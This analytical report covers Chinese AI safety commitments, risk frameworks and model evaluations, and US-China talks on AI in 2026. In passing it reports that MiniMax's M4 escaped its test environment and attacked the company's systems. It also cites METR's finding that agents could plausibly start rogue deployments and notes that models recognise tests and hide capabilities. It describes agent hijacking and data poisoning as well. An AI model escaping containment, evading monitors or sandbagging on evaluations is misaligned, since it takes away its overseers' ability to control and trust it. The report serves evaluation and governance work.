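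The rate also depends on what counts as a release. The nine companies averaged about 95 models each, far more than the number of flagship models any of them has released. Developers often issue one model in several sizes, then add versions for coding, images or cheaper hardware. A company that released a model in eight sizes and published a thorough safety report on only the largest would score 12.5 per cent. The audit goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT, when models were much weaker and there was less reason to test them for severe risks. A count of flagship models since 2024 would probably give a higher rate and be more useful.

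CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026 for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or calendar entry to take over an AI agent. CAISI's decision to test GLM-5.2 suggests that it was not a minor variant, yet CAISI recorded that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on agent security benchmarks.

There seems to be no audit of American releases using the same method, so it is unclear whether 3.6 per cent is low by international standards. Google and Meta have also released many small variants, some of which would lower an American figure. The closest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), in which outside experts graded eight companies. The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns against the unchecked development of powerful AI, so it had little reason to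 be lenient with either country's firms.

Its reviewers placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of the rest. xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud shared a lower tier, and all five disclosed far too little about how they assess risk. On this evidence, the openness of the three leaders is not typical of American companies. Even the leaders fell short, because the reviewers doubted that their external testers were truly independent. The reviewers also praised Chinese firms for some practices that domestic rules require or encourage, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

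### What the companies promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies from several countries promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level, and to publish their risk management plans before the next summit, in Paris. Of the three Chinese companies that joined, Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed later.

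The second set of promises was Chinese. In December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, the trade group that CAICT leads. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek as well as all three from the Seoul list. Concordia AI lists six pledges:

- fund dedicated safety teams
- test models rigorously, including by red teaming
- strengthen data security
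- protect the software and hardware that AI runs on
- increase transparency and allow outside oversight
- support research on frontier safety, especially for agents and robots

Concordia AI called this the strongest collective position on safety yet from Chinese industry, but pointed out that nobody could enforce it and that the Seoul text puts more weight on defining thresholds. Thresholds make compliance easier to check, because a company has either published one or it hasn't, whereas almost any company could say that it had increased transparency.

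CAICT followed up by asking signatories to send details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, so that it could compile good practice. It recommended OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as examples. But companies could answer in full without publishing anything.

At least six of the nine companies in the SemiAnalysis audit had signed the Chinese pledge. The published totals combine all releases since 2021, so they don't show whether disclosure improved after the pledge in December 2024. SemiAnalysis could probably find out by splitting its data at that date, which would be the simplest available test of the promise on transparency.

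#### Compliance by late 2026

AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and called compliance worldwide "patchy". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found a persistent gap between what companies write in their frameworks and what they do. A few Western signatories had at least published frameworks that outsiders could criticise. In July 2025 Chinese companies renewed their domestic pledges under CnAISDA, the national safety network, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek was not among them.

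The Chinese record improved in the second half of 2026. On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would release GLM-5.3 in stages because the model's abilities could be used for harm as well as good. It also offered to help maintainers of open-source software look for vulnerabilities. The newsletter Inferential Gap took this as a sign that Z.ai was expanding its work on frontier safety as its models and finances grew. A staged release gives defenders time to fix software before everyone has the model. But this decision covers only one model, whereas a rule of the kind sought in the Seoul commitments would also apply to later ones.

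MiniMax went further in describing a danger. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reports on the company's new M4 model. According to MiniMax, during training and testing M4 broke published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken and found serious unknown flaws in widely used code. The company said M4 also chained vulnerabilities together to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version and planned to offer them separately to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. Few developers anywhere volunteer such an account of their own product, but it also advertises the model's power, and foreign researchers will not be able to examine the restricted abilities.

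DeepSeek never signed at Seoul, but on 3 December 2026 it published something close to what the Seoul signatories had promised. Its policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains how it works. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the best models already available and assigns it to one of three tiers:

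- **L1:** weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can release the weights after ordinary safety tests.
- **L2:** at least as strong as the best open-weight model, but behind the frontier models that companies offer only through controlled services. DeepSeek must also analyse how close the model comes to its red lines, reduce the risks and obtain approval.
- **L3:** level with those frontier models or ahead of them. DeepSeek can release the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

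Before openly releasing any model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that protect its online service, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. This sensible rule addresses the main weakness of testing a chatbot and then releasing the underlying model. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of weights in the upper two tiers. Its members come from the company's management, safety, legal and product teams, among others, and it can invite outside experts when necessary.

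Because the tiers are relative, a model that is L2 today would become L1 after a competitor released a stronger one. DeepSeek could defend this by arguing that a weaker model adds little danger when anyone can already download a better one. But if several developers adopted the same rule, each release would loosen the restrictions on the next, and they could all advance to a dangerous level without any company facing its strictest test. That makes the red lines, which are supposed to stay fixed, especially important.

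DeepSeek refers to categories from version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This is the clearest sign so far that a leading Chinese developer has used Concordia AI's work in its own rules. About a week before DeepSeek published its 12-page summary, Concordia AI had published unflattering test results for a DeepSeek model. The test may have hastened publication, but DeepSeek would probably have needed more than a week to set up a committee and write the summary.

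The policy is too new for anyone to know whether DeepSeek will follow it. Liu doubts that companies will always keep their own safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests. The first real evidence will come when DeepSeek has an L3 model ready and its competitors have already released theirs.

### Surveys of the public and of researchers

Surveys could show whether ordinary people and working scientists in China share the concerns in official texts, but few include questions about severe risk, and the best-known ones mostly cover other topics.

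In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83 per cent of respondents in China and 39 per cent in the United States agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. Journalists often cite such figures as evidence of Chinese optimism about AI. They may well be right, but someone can enjoy a translation app and still fear an AI that nobody can switch off. Ipsos also recruits its respondents online, and it warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes heavily.

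In the largest international survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. These headline figures combine researchers from all countries, so they don't show whether those in China are more or less worried than others.

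Paper counts are a poor substitute for asking researchers what they think about AI risk. A doctoral student may study how to trick a chatbot because the topic is easy to publish, without having any opinion on extinction. Scientists who sign joint statements do have opinions, but they are a self-selected group. Concordia AI is well placed to survey researchers more broadly because its database of Chinese safety papers already names their senior authors. It could ask them how likely they consider loss of control and whether they would support slowing down AI development. Anonymous answers would be more credible, and a university would be a better host for the survey than an organisation whose work depends on the result.

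### Money, and why papers outrun disclosure

Most of the authors work at universities that already pay their salaries, so the number of papers could rise fast even though, as Corvino argued, independent safety researchers in China have hardly any money. EconoTimes reports his argument that China's funding and its rules for nonprofits favour work inside established institutions, and that few full-time jobs exist outside them. The growth in papers is therefore compatible with almost no growth in organisations that could criticise a developer or a ministry without risking their main source of income.

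Chinese developers also make safety research easier for universities by releasing open-weight models, whether or not the developers do much of that research themselves. An academic in Shanghai can download Qwen or DeepSeek, try to break its safeguards and publish the results without asking the company for access or permission.

Companies contribute to published safety research, but they tend to publish methods rather than test results for their own models. In January 2025, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy wrote a paper on using debates between strong models to help a weaker one supervise them, an approach to overseeing AI that is smarter than its overseers. Employees of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, were the main writers of a 2024 international standard for testing the security of language models. Publishing a clever method improves a company's reputation and helps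 it recruit, whereas competitors can quote a bad result for its latest model and regulators can ask about it.

Chinese developers also face little pressure at home to publish results. If the leading laboratories treat safety mainly as compliance, as Graylin and colleagues found, publishing brings them little further benefit once the regulator is satisfied. Several people Graylin's group met also blamed American chip restrictions, which they said leave laboratories with less computing power for tests. That could explain why companies run fewer tests, though anyone who wants the restrictions lifted has a reason to make this argument. It can't explain why a company would withhold results it already has, since posting them costs almost nothing.

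Regulators could therefore raise the disclosure rate with fairly little effort by requiring developers to publish part of what they already submit. Regulators might not welcome all of the resulting disclosures, because foreign readers would learn how reliably each model avoids politically sensitive subjects as well as how well it resists helping with a cyberattack.

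## Testing the models: Concordia AI's risk ratings beside other assessments

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power can download and test one without waiting for the company to publish safety tests. Concordia AI runs a public platform that turns such outside tests into a risk score for each model. American government testers, a Washington think tank, a commercial security firm and CAICT, the ministry think tank, have also assessed Chinese models, each for their own reasons.

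### The framework behind the ratings

In July 2025 Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a procedure they hoped developers would adopt. Its six steps are risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance, according to AI45Lab's *Publications*, the laboratory's list of its own safety documents.

A developer worried that its model might help someone make a biological weapon would first identify the risk by working out who might misuse the model and what help they would need from it. It would then set thresholds, the levels of danger at which it would have to act. Next it would analyse the risk by testing the model, and evaluate it by comparing the results with the thresholds. If the risk was too high, the developer would mitigate it, perhaps by training the model to refuse certain requests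 or by restricting access. Governance covers who in the company makes these decisions and how much the public can find out about them.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes two kinds of threshold that sort models into three tiers. Yellow lines serve as early warnings, and red lines mark unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on the model's development or public release. One biological red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". To check for it, the framework prescribes existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), including WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench.

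Zhou Bowen's laboratory had worked out the yellow line in more detail in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper named after the slogan that safety should advance in step with capability. The paper presents the yellow line as an addition to Western companies' policies, such as Anthropic's. Models below the line would need only basic testing, and more advanced ones would face stricter checks. This would keep costs low for the many developers whose models are far from dangerous.

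A benchmark score alone can't determine a model's risk rating. The biological red line concerns whether more people can get hold of a dangerous pathogen, whereas WMDP-Bio tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A model that answers them well has knowledge an attacker would find useful, but the attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, so someone has to judge how much difference the model would make.

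*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), which Concordia AI published in November 2026 as a companion to the earlier framework, sets out how to make that judgement. The assessment is based on where people will use a model, who or what might cause harm with it, what the model enables them to do, and how well society could cope. Under this approach, a model can move closer to a red line without becoming more capable. For example, a company that has been running a model on its own servers raises the risk when it releases the weights, because it can no longer watch for misuse.

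*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported reassuring results from the laboratory's first tests under the framework, with every model in the green or yellow zone in all seven areas of risk. No model crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks or AI research that escapes control, but most were persuasive enough to enter the yellow zone for manipulation. The researchers warned that limits in their methods might affect the results. Because AI was changing quickly, they published an update in February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), and the 2025 findings are now mainly of historical interest.

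#### Adapting it to open weights

Concordia AI and the laboratory have since replaced their original framework with version 2.0. Concordia AI wrote the November 2026 companion with Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. Tse and colleagues point out that many of the protections in version 2.0 depend on a developer being able to restrict access to a model, monitor its users or withdraw it. Open release removes all of these options, so they advise developers to set the warning levels for open-weight models more cautiously.

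They also leave loss of control out of the list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. This rule is reasonable for a document meant to rest on evidence, but it fits poorly with their warning that a flaw in a popular open model, such as an ability to game the monitoring meant to catch bad behaviour, could spread to everything other developers build on it. The original developer could issue a fix but couldn't make anyone install it. If the flaw were a tendency to resist shutdown, open release would seem to make loss of control harder to deal with, even if it did nothing to cause it.

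Z.ai had a commercial interest in the answer because it releases powerful models with open weights. The partnership also creates a difficulty for Concordia AI, since any serious monitor of Chinese models has to rate Z.ai's. However, eight people from the two organisations wrote the document, and developers might have been less interested in a framework that no developer had helped to write.

### How the monitoring platform scores a model

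Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in November 2025, with results for models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Its summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, says Concordia AI built the platform because developers' tests of their own models follow no common standard and nobody verifies them, while one-off tests by outsiders don't show whether risks are rising or falling. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and Concordia AI describes it as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risk.

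In each area a model gets two scores. The capability score reflects how well it does on tasks useful to an attacker, such as exploiting a software vulnerability. The safety score reflects how well it behaves, for instance how often it refuses harmful requests. The risk index combines the two, rising with capability and falling with better safeguards.

The summary gives neither the formula nor the scores behind any one model's index, but a made-up example shows how such an index works. Suppose that both scores run from 0 to 100 and that the index is capability multiplied by the share of safety that the model lacks:

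index = capability × (100 − safety) ÷ 100

A model with a capability score of 60 and a safety score of 80 would have an index of 12. If its capability rose to 80, the index would rise by a third, to 16. If its safety score fell to 60 instead, the index would double, to 24. Under a rule like this, a very capable model with good safeguards can easily get a lower index than a mediocre one with poor safeguards. A reader who sees only the index can't tell which kind of model it is.

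Concordia AI partly deals with this by identifying what it calls the risk Pareto frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe, so the models on it have the worst combinations of high capability and low safety. In 2025, most of them were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

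The table gives some of the results from the first report.

| Risk area | Benchmark | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for attacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| Cyberattacks | CyberSecEval2 | Exploiting vulnerabilities | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| Cyberattacks | CyBench | Solving hacking puzzles | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
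| Biology | BioLP-Bench | Finding faults in laboratory protocols | Four models beat human experts |
| Biology | LAB-Bench SeqQA | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Best model 71.5, human level 79 |
| Biology | SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful requests | 15 per cent of models refused over 80 per cent |
| Chemistry | SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful requests | 30 per cent of models refused over 80 per cent |
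| Misuse in general | StrongReject | Resisting 31 ways of jailbreaking | 40 per cent of models scored above 80 |
| Loss of control | MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80, 30 per cent below 50 |

Refusal rates depend heavily on the benchmark. On SciKnowEval, another test of whether models refuse harmful biological requests, 40 per cent of models refused more than four-fifths of the prompts, compared with 15 per cent on SOSBench-Bio, probably because SOSBench-Bio's prompts were harder to recognise as harmful.

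The evidence on loss of control is the least direct. MASK measures honesty, which *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* treats as an early warning sign because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. That makes sense, but a chatbot that lies under pressure is very different from a system that people can't switch off. A model could also honestly report intentions that its users would strongly oppose.

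### From the first report to version 2.0

Concordia AI reported in 2025 that risks had "risen sharply over the past year". The highest risk index reached by any model had gone up by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. This measure is a cumulative maximum, which records the worst model so far and therefore cannot fall, even if every new model is safer than the last. The indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax did fall for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry after an early peak.

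A record is still worth tracking for open-weight models, because a dangerous model remains available after its developer releases a better one. The record matters less for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, since the developer can retire it.

The report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, was more mixed. Concordia AI concluded that risk trends were "splitting apart", with safeguards against misuse improving but safety on loss of control stagnating. This may be partly because safeguards against misuse are easier to train and test. A company can fairly easily train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, and it can check the result by asking more questions. It is much less clear how to make a model honest about its own plans, or how to tell whether the training worked.

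Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. On 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. These increases are much larger than the rises of between 17 and 50 per cent over a whole year, but the two sets of figures may not be comparable because Concordia AI had changed its platform only a few weeks before the announcement.

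Harder tests, a different scale, or both probably explain much of the rise in the August figures. The best scores in 2025 on the old cyber benchmarks were 88.0, 91.7 and 40.0, which average about 73. Perfect marks on all three would raise that average by only 37 per cent. For the index to rise severalfold on those tests, safeguards would have had to get much worse, yet Concordia AI had found in May that safeguards against misuse were improving.

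The rise could still be real. Once models get nearly everything right on a test, it can't measure further progress, but a harder test may. If the best model could solve 5 per cent of a set of difficult hacking tasks in 2025 and 20 per cent in 2026, an attacker could use it for four times as many of those tasks. Concordia AI could separate the effect of changing the tests from real progress by running its 2025 models through the 2026 tests and publishing both sets of scores.

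Other tests also suggest that part of the change is real. In late 2025 Concordia AI described PACEbench, a set of realistic hacking tests from Shanghai AI Laboratory and other Chinese institutions. Seven frontier models could exploit some simple vulnerabilities but did much worse against networks of several machines, and none got past real defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks.

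About a year later, the security research firm Irregular tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in controlled simulations. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The model also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. A model that usually failed an attack would still be credited with completing it, but this standard suits an attacker who can keep trying, though the failed attempts might alert the target. PACEbench and Irregular's scenarios are different tests, so their results can't be compared to measure the improvement, but the 2025 conclusion no longer looks reliable.

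### Chinese and American models on the same tests

OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models did best in Concordia AI's first report. Their risk indices stayed low in all four areas, and only these two families consistently scored above 80 for resisting jailbreaks. Since GPT and Claude models were also among the most capable in the biology tests, their low indices must be due mostly to better safeguards rather than weak capabilities.

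Below them, a developer's nationality was a poor guide to risk. The risk index rose steeply in biology for Tencent's Hunyuan, but it also rose steeply in loss of control for Grok, made by the American company xAI. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax were getting safer on most measures. The Future of Life Institute's grades follow a similar pattern. The similarity doesn't come from using the same test, since the institute mainly graded companies' policies and openness, while Concordia AI tested how models behave.

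Open-weight and proprietary models also scored about the same on safety overall, although the most capable models were mostly proprietary. In biology, the open-weight models scored notably lower. These results apply only to models as their developers released them, which is a serious limitation for any model that users can alter.

Concordia AI has ties to Chinese developers but doesn't seem to have favoured them. It put two American companies at the top, singled out a Tencent model for a steep rise in risk, and published unflattering results for a DeepSeek model in November 2026. A less obvious temptation is to overstate risks, since an organisation that advises on AI risk may get more attention when risks are rising sharply. The headline about indices rising severalfold would have been more useful with a sentence on how much the tests had changed.

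### What American evaluators looked for

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. By June 2026, the department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months after the models came out, according to *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington.

Agent hijacking is prominent in these American assessments, and CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for it. Evaluators typically count how often an agent follows a hidden instruction while doing an ordinary job. The user is the victim of a hijacking, so a company that uses a Chinese model for customer service would have good reason to care about the results. Concordia AI's 2025 summary concentrates instead on users who deliberately ask for something harmful.

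A poor result for a Chinese model suits the department, which enforces American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and serves a government that wants other countries to buy American AI. CAISI can still be right about GLM-5.2, and other researchers can check its result by downloading the model and repeating the test.

Remler is openly concerned with national security. The report covers seven developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It sorts the dangers into three domains: military uses, cyberattacks and biological weapons; censorship, surveillance and espionage; and economic dependence on Chinese technology. In each domain, Remler considers both how the Party might use the models and what might result simply from their spread abroad.

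The best-known number in it is that agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. A ratio can be misleading without the rates behind it. Rates of 1 and 12 per cent give the same ratio as rates of 8 and 96 per cent, but a business might tolerate a rate of 12 per cent and would be foolish to accept one of 96 per cent. The choice of number is also odd because Remler argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do, not by how they compare with American ones.

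The argument itself is good, because a model that could run a cyberattack by itself would be dangerous to Americans even if an American model were better at it. Concordia AI's red lines follow the same logic, marking levels of harm that would be unacceptable from any country's model.

Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of the report with a summary, gives more of its figures. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 solved about 50 to 56 per cent of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, which is within 5 to 10 percentage points of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. On a test of virology skills, DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 per cent, against a human average of 22.6 per cent. The report places Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind American ones overall.

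These are mostly familiar public benchmarks, and the report's conclusions go well beyond what they measure. The report treats the coding results as a sign that Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and the planning of military operations, though it acknowledges that energy use and slow responses have limited their deployment. Skill at fixing software is fairly indirect evidence of that. The virology result is more worrying in itself, but DeepSeek-R1 was nearly a year and a half old when the report came out, so it is a poor guide to newer models, which may be better at virology, better safeguarded, or both.

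Estimates of the American lead in AI vary widely. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put it at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely caught up in quality. Others replied that good benchmark scores don't prove that Chinese companies have solved their shortage of computing power. The length of the lead matters for safety because, with open weights, a capability that an American company offers only through a monitored service may be free to download from a Chinese company within months if the lead is under a year.

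Remler was an AI adviser at the State Department before joining CNAS. The report recommends more government testing, more pressure on Chinese AI and more coordination among allies. The editors of the Chinese translation warned readers that it reflected a confrontational American outlook rather than objective fact. Coefficient Giving, an American funder, paid for the report and also supports FAR.AI, which has hosted workshops with Concordia AI. The same funder therefore supports both a report that treats Chinese models as a threat and a group that cooperates with Chinese researchers, so knowing who funds an evaluator doesn't help much in predicting its conclusions.

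Remler also wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model release. A quick assessment would help companies decide whether to adopt the model. But the deadline would leave evaluators little time to study how a model behaves over long tasks, so they would have to rely mainly on automatic benchmarks.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT published full results in November 2025 for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Concordia AI reports that the tests covered faults, such as invented facts and broken code, and misuse, such as writing malware. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

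In the most worrying test, people without expert knowledge asked for attack code in ordinary language. They got working code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could cause real harm unchanged. Models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used more advanced tricks. When testers supplied code and asked for a malicious rewrite, the models resisted only 53.7 per cent of requests.

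CAICT's tests found high risks when amateurs used the models, while PACEbench, from about the same period, found no significant threat yet. But CAICT counted how often a model would write harmful code, while PACEbench tested whether a model could break into a defended network. A model that fails PACEbench's test may still be useful to a criminal who knows how to do the rest.

CAICT's customers are an obvious source of bias. According to ChinAI, companies registered their products for the 2026 round of tests in June and July and could expect certificates and published results afterwards. Developers can choose not to register models they know are weak. The ministry that controls CAICT also wants Chinese AI to succeed. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2025), which accompanied the coding results, aims to meet companies' need for a practical safety framework and to promote the "high-quality development"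 of AI. These incentives favour good results, so the finding that 11 of 15 Chinese models carried medium or high risk is fairly credible, although most of CAICT's results are anonymous and no particular company had to answer for them.

CAICT has since moved closer to Concordia AI's concerns. In February 2026 it released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which Concordia AI calls the most comprehensive overhaul of CAICT's tests so far. The original 2024 benchmark covered content, attacks on models and applications. The new one adds tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, and for particular sectors such as energy.

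CAICT's work counts against one of Remler's broader claims, that Chinese AI governance is "not about safety in the Western sense" but an instrument of political control. CAICT is affiliated with the state, and it put considerable effort into testing whether models would write working malware for amateurs.

The evaluators agree most closely on cyber risk. Concordia AI, CAICT and Remler all found that Chinese models could help attackers, and Irregular's result for GLM-5.3 is consistent with this. Concordia AI and CAICT also found that most of the models they tested had weak protection against determined attempts to bypass their safeguards. The two organisations have worked together, so their findings aren't fully independent, but they used different tests. There is less agreement on biology. Concordia AI and Remler both cite models that outperform people on some tests, whereas CAICT's 2025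 report did not discuss biological misuse.

Remler and Concordia AI disagree about where the danger comes from. Remler holds that the greatest risks come from the Chinese political system, while Concordia AI's tests take no account of who governs the country where a developer is based. No benchmark can settle this, because models from Hangzhou and San Francisco with the same hacking ability would get the same score. People who study governments are the ones to judge what a security service might do with that ability.

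### What public benchmarks miss

Concordia AI, CAICT and most other outside testers can test only the models they can access. Developers often use stronger models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI, examined some of these in the first half of 2026 with the agreement of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

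No Chinese company took part, and no outsider is known to have had similar access to one. Comparisons of Chinese and American models on public benchmarks therefore cover only what the companies have chosen to release. A Chinese laboratory's unreleased model might be slightly or much better than its public one. MiniMax's account of M4 attacking the company's own systems suggests that this difference matters in practice, but outsiders know about M4's behaviour only because MiniMax described it.

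Open weights present the opposite problem, since anyone can download the model and change it. Tse and colleagues warn that someone who has trained away a model's safeguards can pass the altered copy on to others who lack the skill to make one. Even fine-tuning (further training on new examples) for a harmless purpose can weaken safeguards, so a hospital that adapted a model to its own records might make it less safe without realising it.

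The safety score of an open-weight model therefore describes only the version first released. In the made-up example above, a model with a capability of 60 and a safety score of 80 had an index of 12. If someone removed its safeguards completely, the index would rise to 60, five times as high, with no change in capability. When judging the risk from skilled attackers, it is safer to rely mainly on the capability score and assume they will remove the safeguards. The largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which limits this risk somewhat. Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

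Tests can also miss deliberately hidden faults. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data, for example to make the model misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes research suggesting that such attacks take relatively few resources, whatever the size of the model. A standard benchmark is unlikely to contain the phrase, so a poisoned model could score very well.

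Perhaps the hardest problem is that models can recognise a test. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Fattahi (2026) lists among the report's main findings that models are learning to tell safety evaluations from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. TC260 described the same behaviour in its September framework. No index, including Concordia AI's, can fully correct for this. The risk index ends up too low, because models that hide what they can do get capability scores that are too low, and models that behave well because they suspect a test get safety scores that are too high.

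## What China's government and companies did when restraint was proposed in 2026

In autumn 2026, American researchers asked Concordia AI's staff whether China would match an American slowdown. No test of a model can answer that question, and China has not faced that choice because the US government has never offered to slow down. The best-known proposal came from American executives, and Trump rejected it. Chinese officials did respond to it in public, and they negotiated smaller steps with Washington. Meanwhile, Chinese companies kept having to choose what to release and how.

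### From the May agreement to the call for a slowdown

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that he and Xi had agreed to start government talks on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The ministry gave no agenda, but Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wanted the talks to keep powerful AI models out of the hands of non-state actors, which would include terrorists and criminal gangs.

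Concordia AI analysed the agreement a few days later in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). It expected the talks to end a two-year freeze and thought they could lead to larger breakthroughs, but warned that the agenda and format were unclear. It also credited the previous round, held in Geneva in May 2024, for that year's agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment considers the Geneva round a failure. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, and the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

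The nuclear agreement may have owed more to later conversations between senior leaders. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former Biden administration official recalls that China at first gave American requests to discuss AI "essentially a cold shoulder". Beijing changed its mind after realising that other countries were looking to the two powers for leadership, and that talking had little downside. This is a reason not to read too much into the 2026 agreement either, since a government with little to lose can join a dialogue whether or not it is worried about AI.

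Concordia AI also summarised what Chinese foreign policy experts wrote around the time of Trump's visit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She preferred narrow work on shared risks, such as technical exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the nuclear agreement to other nuclear powers. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insisted on reciprocity and wrote that China would not accept rules that Washington had defined alone. She also warned against treating security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models.

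None of the experts in Concordia AI's summary proposed that either country slow down. Concordia AI noted that these views were not official policy, but they proved a good guide to what Beijing would accept in September.

Bessent had expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start. In the meantime, Xi spoke at the Shanghai conference on 17 July, and China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding countries. Trivium China (2026) doubts that the new body will gain much influence, because many earlier Chinese-led platforms have faded away.

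After several AI systems escaped their test environments over the summer, Amodei published an essay on the weekend of 12 and 13 September asking developers to slow their work so that safety research could catch up. *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. Amodei wanted China's cooperation, but he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping US restrictions on advanced chips.

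On Monday 14 September the Chinese foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", as ABC News reported. A day later Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries increasingly needed to cooperate on AI.

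The ministry's reply is only limited evidence that Beijing opposed a mutual slowdown. The package it was responding to asked China both to slow down and to accept American efforts to hold it back, and even a government that wanted a mutual slowdown might have objected to that. But such a government could also have made a counter-offer, such as discussing pacing if Washington eased the chip restrictions. There is no public sign that Beijing did so, which is some evidence against the idea that it was waiting for a partner to slow down with.

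### What the two governments agreed

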